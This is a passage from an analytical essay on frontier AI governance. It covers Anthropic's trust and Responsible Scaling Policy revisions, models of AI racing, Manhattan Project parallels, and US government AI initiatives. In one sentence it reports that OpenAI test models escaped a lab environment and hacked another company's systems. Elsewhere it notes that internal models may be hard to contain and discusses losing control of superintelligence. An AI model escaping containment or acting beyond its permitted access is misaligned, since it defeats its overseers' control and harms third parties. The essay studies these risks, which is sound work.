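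Because the trust alone elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Under the founders' plan for their own departure, once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which slows a takeover. If Class T stock ever reaches someone who is not bound by the mission, the directors will still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

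Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the company's structure may lead to decisions that conflict with financial interests in the short, medium or long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The warning helps the mission because it makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they were misled.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

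Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out what the company promises to do about catastrophic risk. Originally, if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards before going further. The safeguards were grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If capabilities ran ahead of the safeguards, the first version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

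These rules affected what Anthropic did. In May 2025 it activated the third level for its most capable models, with tighter security against theft and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy made it develop those filters. The company has revised the policy eight times, sometimes tightening and loosening it in the same version.

| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
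|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; internal critics and outside experts comment on assessments | Full testing every six months instead of three; ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stricter safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
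| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months; public safety goals; promise to match rivals' better safeguards if the cost is similar | The pledge to pause; protection against theft by states becomes a recommendation for the industry |
| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews, approves the reviewers and gets regular briefings | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rules on updating the analysis of individual models refined | |
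| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a Risk Report | At least 200 employees, not all with regular clearance, see the full reports |

The timing of the May 2025 change is awkward, because Anthropic relaxed the third level in the same month that it first had to meet that level. The company says that a biological attack would most likely involve many people getting around a model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model add little to the danger. That is plausible for biological weapons, but an employee who steals a model can also sell it, and the explanation is less reassuring about that risk.

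Anthropic has also admitted to small breaches of its safety policy. In the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days late, used weaker methods than it should have in some tests, and did not design others to show the required safety margin. It judged the risk minimal in every case and then rewrote the rules to be more flexible, as its page of policy updates (2026) records. Its honesty is welcome, but Anthropic itself found the breaches, judged how serious they were and wrote the new rules, and nobody outside the company was in a position to object.

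### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy opened with this promise until February 2026, but Version 3.0 has no such sentence.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Second, it had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the US federal government had not. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report on the security of model weights described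 the highest level of protection, against the most capable states, as currently not possible. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while careless rivals carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund add, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that a rule imposing a costly pause when a model crosses a threshold gives the company a reason to deny that the model has crossed it. They also show that the pledge was never unconditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The 2024 version widened the exception to any case where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

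Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the policy was an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A critic commenting on the post recalled that employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some no longer put any value on AI labs' safety commitments.

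Williams and Freund were hostile at first but became more favourable. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and they think the new Risk Reports are valuable because they cover models used only inside the company. They are right that an open retreat is better than a secret one. Still, Anthropic knew about competition in 2023, and it withdrew its promise to pause because stopping would be expensive, which is the situation the promise was meant for.

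Two narrower promises to delay remain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies them to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else, it will delay such a model as needed. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Neither promise applies to a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards, the situation that originally worried Anthropic's founders. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but does not commit to one.

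Even the definition of "highly capable" leaves room for argument. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a model does not cross the threshold merely because progress is much faster than it would be without AI's help; overall progress must also speed up. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as without it. Under the July wording, that finding alone would not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold.

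### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down anyway. Dario Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, and would wait longer if it was still not satisfied. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Staff who moved to security work found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems.

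Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. On the day of the listing he had promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure", and the delay was the first evidence that he meant it. Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models earlier that year, at some commercial cost. But 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, and he says Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

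Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The November delays are evidence that Anthropic's managers were willing to do so, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could have required them to.

### Who can say no?

| | DeepMind's safety board | Anthropic's managers | Anthropic's trust |
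|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse | In theory the board; in practice Google | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The trustees, through four directors or by refusing some Risk Reports |
| On what information | One meeting's worth | Everything the company knows | Briefings, full Risk Reports and whatever they reasonably request |
| At what cost | A dispute with the owner, which paid for everything | Revenue, and ground lost to rivals | A conflict with the founders and perhaps the staff |
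| Has anyone done so? | No | Yes, in November 2026 | Not in any publicly known case |

The trust's most direct power is its right to refuse a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, normally decide whether the risks are acceptable and then inform the board and the trust. But both the board and the trust have to approve the report if the case for accepting the risks rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, which is the argument Anthropic would most likely need in a race.

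The managers write the report, so they can avoid the vote by concluding that the risk is low in itself. This recreates the incentive that Williams and Freund saw in the old thresholds. The reports come out every few months rather than with each model, so a model may already be in use when the trustees read the full assessment. The board can also rewrite the policy after consulting the trust, without needing its agreement. But the trust chooses most of the board, so it could replace directors who tried to remove it from the process.

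DeepMind's arrangement failed because it was badly designed. The founders gave up ownership before they had a working board, the board included people who were about to become rivals, and its terms were secret. Google then went ahead with the Pentagon contract, which tested the condition on military use. Project Mario's design, by contrast, was never tried. Google refused to create the board, so nobody knows whether three independent members would have stood up to Alphabet over a model worth billions.

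Anthropic's pledge to pause also failed to bind the company, although no model ever required a pause. The trust has not failed, because it has not faced a public test. It may have changed decisions in private, and board members may behave better just because they know the trustees can remove them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trust has this influence or simply agrees with the managers.

A real test would require the trustees to want a delay that the founders opposed, and delay is becoming more expensive. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within a year. These payments average about $1.3 billion a week, or $8 billion over a six-week delay, whether or not the company has a new model to sell. It can afford them for now, with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of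 September, plus the proceeds of the listing. Amodei argues that this money makes it easier to resist commercial pressure, and in the short run he is probably right. In January his team has to decide whether security is good enough to start training the next model. The trustees will be briefed, but the published policy gives them no separate vote on when training starts.

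## Did the founding stories set off a race between the labs?

A lab founded to stop a rival from being first also gives that rival a new competitor. If several founders do this in turn, they may create the race they feared, in which labs move faster or take less care because another lab might get there first. Whether that happened depends on how the older labs responded to the new ones.

### From DeepMind to "code red"

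Google's purchase of DeepMind led Altman and Musk to found OpenAI. Distrust of OpenAI's leaders led to Anthropic, and Musk's quarrel with them contributed to xAI. By 2025, people who had helped found or run OpenAI were running four of its competitors: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati had started.

The labs showed little sign of racing in the first seven years after OpenAI's founding. OpenAI and DeepMind competed for researchers and published results, but neither offered the public a general chatbot. Google had built one, called LaMDA, but kept it inside the company. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up because mistakes would damage its reputation.

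Anthropic was also holding back the first version of Claude at the time. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders rushed out ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, a rumour about Claude started the race that Anthropic had hoped to avoid.

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red", moved teams onto AI products and asked the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help. According to The New York Times, Google also planned to speed up its fairness and ethics reviews and was ready to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. It announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Employees later told Bloomberg that Google had overridden an internal review that found Bard wasn't ready, while Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority. In December 2025, after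 Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI.

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best evidence that the founding stories set off a race, because Google both sped up and took less care. OpenAI, which was founded to keep Google from dominating AI, had pushed Google into releasing more, sooner. But Google was alarmed by ChatGPT's popularity, and a start-up with no mission might have launched an equally popular product.

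### A model of racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a small mathematical model to show why careful people might still race. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
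3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI.
4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

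Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 1 know neither their own capability nor each other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Its rival has the same reason to lower its own safety level, and the two keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5.

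Both teams stop at 0.5. A team that went down to 0.4 would again win 59.5 per cent of the time, but its expected payoff would be 0.238, less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. Going up to 0.6 would also lower its payoff, to 0.243. Neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed completely safe.

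The general rule comes from weighing the same gain against the same loss. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

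Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
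| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make outcomes worse throughout this table. A founding story can add to both by leading someone to start another team and leading that team's staff to believe that a rival's victory would be terrible. Brockman and Sutskever's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" implies an enmity level (e) close to 1.

Less obviously, information about rivals also raises the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing about its rivals has to choose one policy for all cases. Frontier labs can see one another's scores on public tests but have to guess about unreleased models, so they fall somewhere between the last two columns.

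Adding teams can reduce the danger. Going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent when skill matters far more than cutting corners (μ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and they rarely win in a large field.

### Where the model falls short

The model fixes the number of teams in advance, so it cannot be used to test whether a founding story causes anyone to enter. It also gives every team the same enmity and strategy, so it cannot represent a team that is more careful than its competitors, as Anthropic argues it is when justifying its own existence. The teams do not learn from one another's safety research, answer to a government or agree to slow down together. The percentages in the table illustrate how the pressures work and are not forecasts.

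Each team also chooses only once, whereas labs decide again with every model. *To regulate or not* (2019) therefore describes a race with many rounds, in which a team's risk of a setback grows with the share of rounds it plays unsafely.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants for a race of this kind. In each round, a participant could move forward one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely for a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback for any player who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

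The two researchers had predicted that people facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent would play more safely than people facing 60 per cent, and that cautious people would play more safely than bold ones. The results supported neither prediction. The opponent's behaviour mattered most. An unsafe move by one player nearly doubled the odds that the other would play unsafely in the next round, other things being equal.

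The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since being ahead clearly reduced unsafe play in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers also turned to these questions after their original predictions failed, so the results need to be replicated. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. Still, if people copy a rival's carelessness even when only they will suffer for it, Google's reaction to ChatGPT is easy to understand.

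### Racing against a German bomb

The physicists who built the atomic bomb also believed they were in a race. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German programme, so he assumed that German physicists were as good as his own. The assumption was reasonable, and it also helped his case for speeding up.

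By the end of that year the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. They continued research but never organised it into a large industrial programme, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. British intelligence had largely worked this out by the end of 1943. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept it as a final conclusion while any doubt remained. Samuel Goudsmit was the scientific head of the Alsos Mission, which followed the Allied armies to find out what the Germans had done. In November 1944, eight months before the Trinity test, he concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

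The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos because Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls his shock in March 1944 when Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's director, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat asked to leave once it was evident that the Germans had given up, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had a thick file accusing him of spying. He easily refuted it, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

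Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He believed these people were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

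Fear of a rival started the American project, but the project did not need that fear to continue. By late 1944 it had its own factories, staff and political backers, and a new enemy. An AI lab founded to keep Google from winning could likewise continue even if that reason no longer applied.

Rivals responded differently in the atomic bomb and AI races. The Manhattan Project did not lead German officials to speed up their work, since they thought nobody could build a bomb in time for the war. AI companies watch one another constantly, so a founder who joins the race out of fear can cause a slow rival to speed up.

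### Who objected, and when

Most of the organised dissent in the Manhattan Project came from Chicago in the last two months before Hiroshima, after the main work there was finished. In June 1945 the Franck Report, by a committee of seven, recommended demonstrating the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. It warned that a surprise attack would make international control much harder. Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard collected 70 signatures for a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. At Los Alamos, where people were busy preparing the test, Oppenheimer discouraged Edward Teller from circulating the petition.

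AI researchers have objected earlier and in public. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that automation. The signatories are describing the trap in the model, in which each company might prefer a slower race but none wants to be the only one to slow down.

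The employees' open letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a lab environment and hacked another company's systems, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signers asked for a way to slow down later, not a slowdown now, so people could sign without agreeing on whether it was time to slow down.

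Many of the signers did not agree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee, Danny Sawyer, who thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam hopes that the new rules will not expand too far. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of worry than of support for any particular policy. Executives also had little to lose by signing, since the statement required nothing of their own companies.

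*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) suggests that the worry has since grown. More than two dozen people told Mills about the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and tests suggest these models are hard, perhaps impossible, to contain. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. Several fear that executives will put profit first.

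Anonymous sources who choose to speak to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, but Anthropic did not play down the problem. Its spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the hardest safety work is still ahead. Keeping it internal would not end the race either, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Musk made a similar point in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

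After Rotblat left Los Alamos, he moved into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. Some of the best-known people to leave an AI lab over its direction have instead founded another lab. The Manhattan Project had no competitor for Rotblat to join, and no investor would have funded him to start one. An AI researcher with the same doubts can raise billions of dollars to start a lab, which makes leaving easier but may add another team to the race.

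### Would the labs have raced anyway?

Companies were competing hard for AI talent before OpenAI existed, and Nvidia would sell chips to anyone who could pay. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against one another for a company made up of Geoffrey Hinton and two students, and Google won with $44 million. Facebook opened its own AI laboratory a year later. Of the four bidders, only DeepMind had a founding story about AGI.

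In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a race driven only by money. Three labs choose how much computing power to devote to making their models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three. In the main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a single rule that bound all three labs and served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent.

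Gan then asks why the labs refuse to wait another month when waiting would remove so much danger. He calculates that impatience and each lab's disregard for the losses it might cause the other two account for less than a tenth of their reluctance, and he attributes the rest to the commercial prize. But he assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on such research, then sets the commercial motive strong enough to make them do so. He has therefore calculated how strong that motive would have to be, without measuring its actual strength. He also takes the speed and the risk from another group's scenario.

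Even so, the model is a useful check on the founding stories, because none of its labs thinks a rival is wicked. Enmity in the older model does not require that belief either. It can come from money as easily as from distrust, since a company that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres will mind losing to any rival.

The labs were under pressure from investors in 2026. In September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work, even as Musk declared that "Dario is right." Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of the share sale. Executives may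 well mean such warnings but be unable to act on them while they are raising money to go faster.

Profit explains the early years less well. In 2015 an AGI laboratory had no product and no prospect of one, so OpenAI's first supporters were donors. Microsoft invested only in 2019, when OpenAI already had a team. Google had the most money and a working chatbot, but releasing a chatbot that made things up could damage its search business. If profit had been the only motive, Google might have waited for some time. OpenAI had no such business to protect, and its founding story had helped it recruit staff and raise money.

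The founding stories probably started the race earlier and drew more labs into it, and money keeps it going. It is hard to say how much earlier. Someone else would eventually have released a popular chatbot, and Google, Meta and the Chinese companies would have responded for ordinary business reasons. The founders changed little if that would have happened by 2024, but if it would have taken until 2030, they took away several years the world could have used to prepare.

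Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the day could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so nobody could have learned much about those dangers from them. He has a point about technical research, but governments could have used the time to train inspectors and write laws, neither of which requires a dangerous model.

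Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. OpenAI's original promise to share its work would have had some of that effect if its rivals had done the same. In practice, releases are late and incomplete, and they reach people who have made no commitments.

### Has there been a race to the top?

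Anthropic's founders hoped to start a race to the top instead. Amodei says that rivals become more interested in a practice "almost without fail" once a few recruits have cited it. This is his own recollection, and his company benefits from the claim. The dates when labs adopted such practices offer a more independent test.

| Practice | Anthropic | Rivals | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
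| Policy tying safeguards to a model's capabilities | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta and xAI, February 2025 | Government requests and an international pledge; California law from 2026 |
| Published principles for a model's behaviour | May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 | Public arguments about political bias and refusals |
| Stronger safeguards against biological misuse | May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Models at both companies reaching similar abilities |
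| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | September 2026 | OpenAI promised it within days | Alarm over the hacking incident; a White House accord |

In the clearest and most recent case of imitation, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company much as bank supervisors do, and Altman said publicly that it was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, Outlook India reported. No law required this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed on 29 September. According to Amodei, the accord encourages steps similar to Anthropic's across the industry.

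Judging by the dates, governments seem to have done more than imitation between labs to spread capability-based safety policies. The nonprofit METR had helped to develop the idea, and Anthropic was the first to adopt it. Britain then asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks by the next one, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that same month. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing governments that the request was reasonable, but the slower companies seem to have acted because of the deadline. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so the fact that they still do is little evidence of whether they are imitating each other.

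Interpretability research, Amodei's favourite example, began outside Anthropic. Chris Olah, who leads the work there, had done similar research at Google and OpenAI. Anthropic may have led its rivals to spend more on interpretability, but some of the original ideas came from those rivals.

Most of these practices take a lab little time. Stopping sets a lab back more, and no other lab followed Anthropic when it held back Claude in 2022. OpenAI reportedly paused in September 2026, before Anthropic's delay in November. Both came after that summer's hacking incident, which is a likelier cause than either company's example.

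Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. Anthropic can push rivals harder to improve their safety practices if it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Rivals have to match its models to stay in business, but they can choose which of its safety practices to copy. Gan makes a related point about the White House accord. Audits can lower the risk at a given speed, but in his model they do not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

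Labs can also follow one another in lowering safety standards. In April 2025 OpenAI adopted an exception, much like the one Anthropic had adopted in 2024, that allows it to be less careful if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. A single careless company could therefore trigger both exceptions.

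## What have governments done with the comparison?

In 2015 Altman used "a Manhattan Project for AI" to describe a private lab. By the end of 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress had used almost the same words for a federal programme, and a year later the White House compared a new science initiative to the wartime project. Neither gave the government control of a frontier lab. Others have drawn on nuclear history to argue for inspections, treaties and prison sentences.

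### The call for a national project

The most detailed plan is *The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would not have to own the labs. They might work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, and return to civilian products once the most dangerous period was over.

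Aschenbrenner's main argument is that Chinese spies could take a start-up's best model whenever they liked, and that only the state can provide the vetting, surveillance and physical protection to stop them. He also thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American military power, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI in November 2023.

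He insists that this is mainly a forecast. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, to help change minds in Washington. OpenAI's hacking incident in July 2026 came close to that, but the government's main response was September's one-page voluntary accord. His deadline has not passed, but a government project looks less inevitable than he thought.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. The plan would have given these companies public money without necessarily changing who ran them, so it did not address Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives. The commission can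 only advise, and by December 2026 Congress had not set up the programme.

In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

### Genesis and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order put the Department of Energy in charge of building an American Science and Security Platform, which TRT World describes as a single system combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services, AI agents and federal scientific data. The department had 90 days to list the computing resources it could use and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. The order also requires the platform to meet federal rules on classified information and supply-chain security, according to the text in Ballotpedia's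 *Executive Order* (2025).

The department's laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began as Manhattan Project sites. But the order does not call for building AGI, and Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* points out that it named no budget and no measurable scientific result. AI developers have since promised $2.4 billion of computing, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). That is about a fifteenth of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's prices, and roughly what the four largest American spenders put into capital projects in a little over a day. These companies are contributing to the government's work, whereas the government paid the companies that worked for it during the war.

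| | Manhattan Project | Aschenbrenner's project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb before Germany | Superintelligence before China | Faster scientific discovery |
| Who does the work | The Army and its contractors | Merged labs under government direction | National laboratories, with companies' help |
| Money | About $2 billion from taxpayers | Trillions from Congress | No budget in the order; $2.4 billion of computing from developers |
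| Secrecy | Very few workers knew the purpose | Vetted staff at a secure site | A public order, with security rules for the platform |
| What counts as success | A working bomb | Surviving the arrival of superintelligence | Not defined |

Townhall urges the president to have Genesis cure cancer before his term ends, which would give it a single goal. Tooze finds the White House's choice of the Manhattan Project as a precedent ironic, because that project began the era of government-funded research at large universities, a system the Trump administration strongly opposes.

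The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, sounds more warlike. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares it to Roosevelt's decision to entrust the bomb to the military in 1942, because the force places superintelligence inside the security apparatus and, for now, leaves Congress out. Its task is modest compared with that of the Manhattan Project, which had to build factories. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force will coordinate federal policy, consult groups from AI companies to religious organisations, and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

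### Would a race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions needed to justify a national race to superintelligence, and try to show that they make a case against racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, which must include some way to defeat a rival's nuclear retaliation. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

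If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have reason to attack it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways around this:

1. China has not noticed what superintelligence could do. But then the United States has nobody to race.
2. The United States hides the project. Its demand for power, chips and researchers would make that very difficult.
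3. China thinks it has a good chance of winning and so prefers to keep racing. But then the race is close, and the United States has no comfortable lead to spend on safety.

Better security might stop China from stealing the models and erasing the American lead, but that would give China more reason to strike.

If the assumptions are right, an accident is also more likely. Superintelligence could overpower every army and every rival AI only if it improved extremely fast, since otherwise other countries would catch up, and the faster it improved, the less time there would be to work out how to control it. If the project succeeded, the few people running it would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, so a race meant to protect democracy from China might end American democracy.

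Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other will. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, here with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If p is the chance that China will hold back, holding back is worth 10p to the United States on average. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent.

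The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, set here at 2, and much of the argument about a national project is a disagreement about that value. Someone who believes that a careful American project would bring safety and lasting democratic leadership might set it at 12. Racing would then be better whatever China did, and the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did.

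A government that wants to hold back may still decide that it can't. Katzke and Futerman imagine one that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. Even imperfect inspections would reverse the decision if they cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

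Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could do this because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary civilian AI. That may be true of a fenced-off government site, but it is much less true of today's labs, which train their most powerful models in the same kinds of data centres that serve their customers.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

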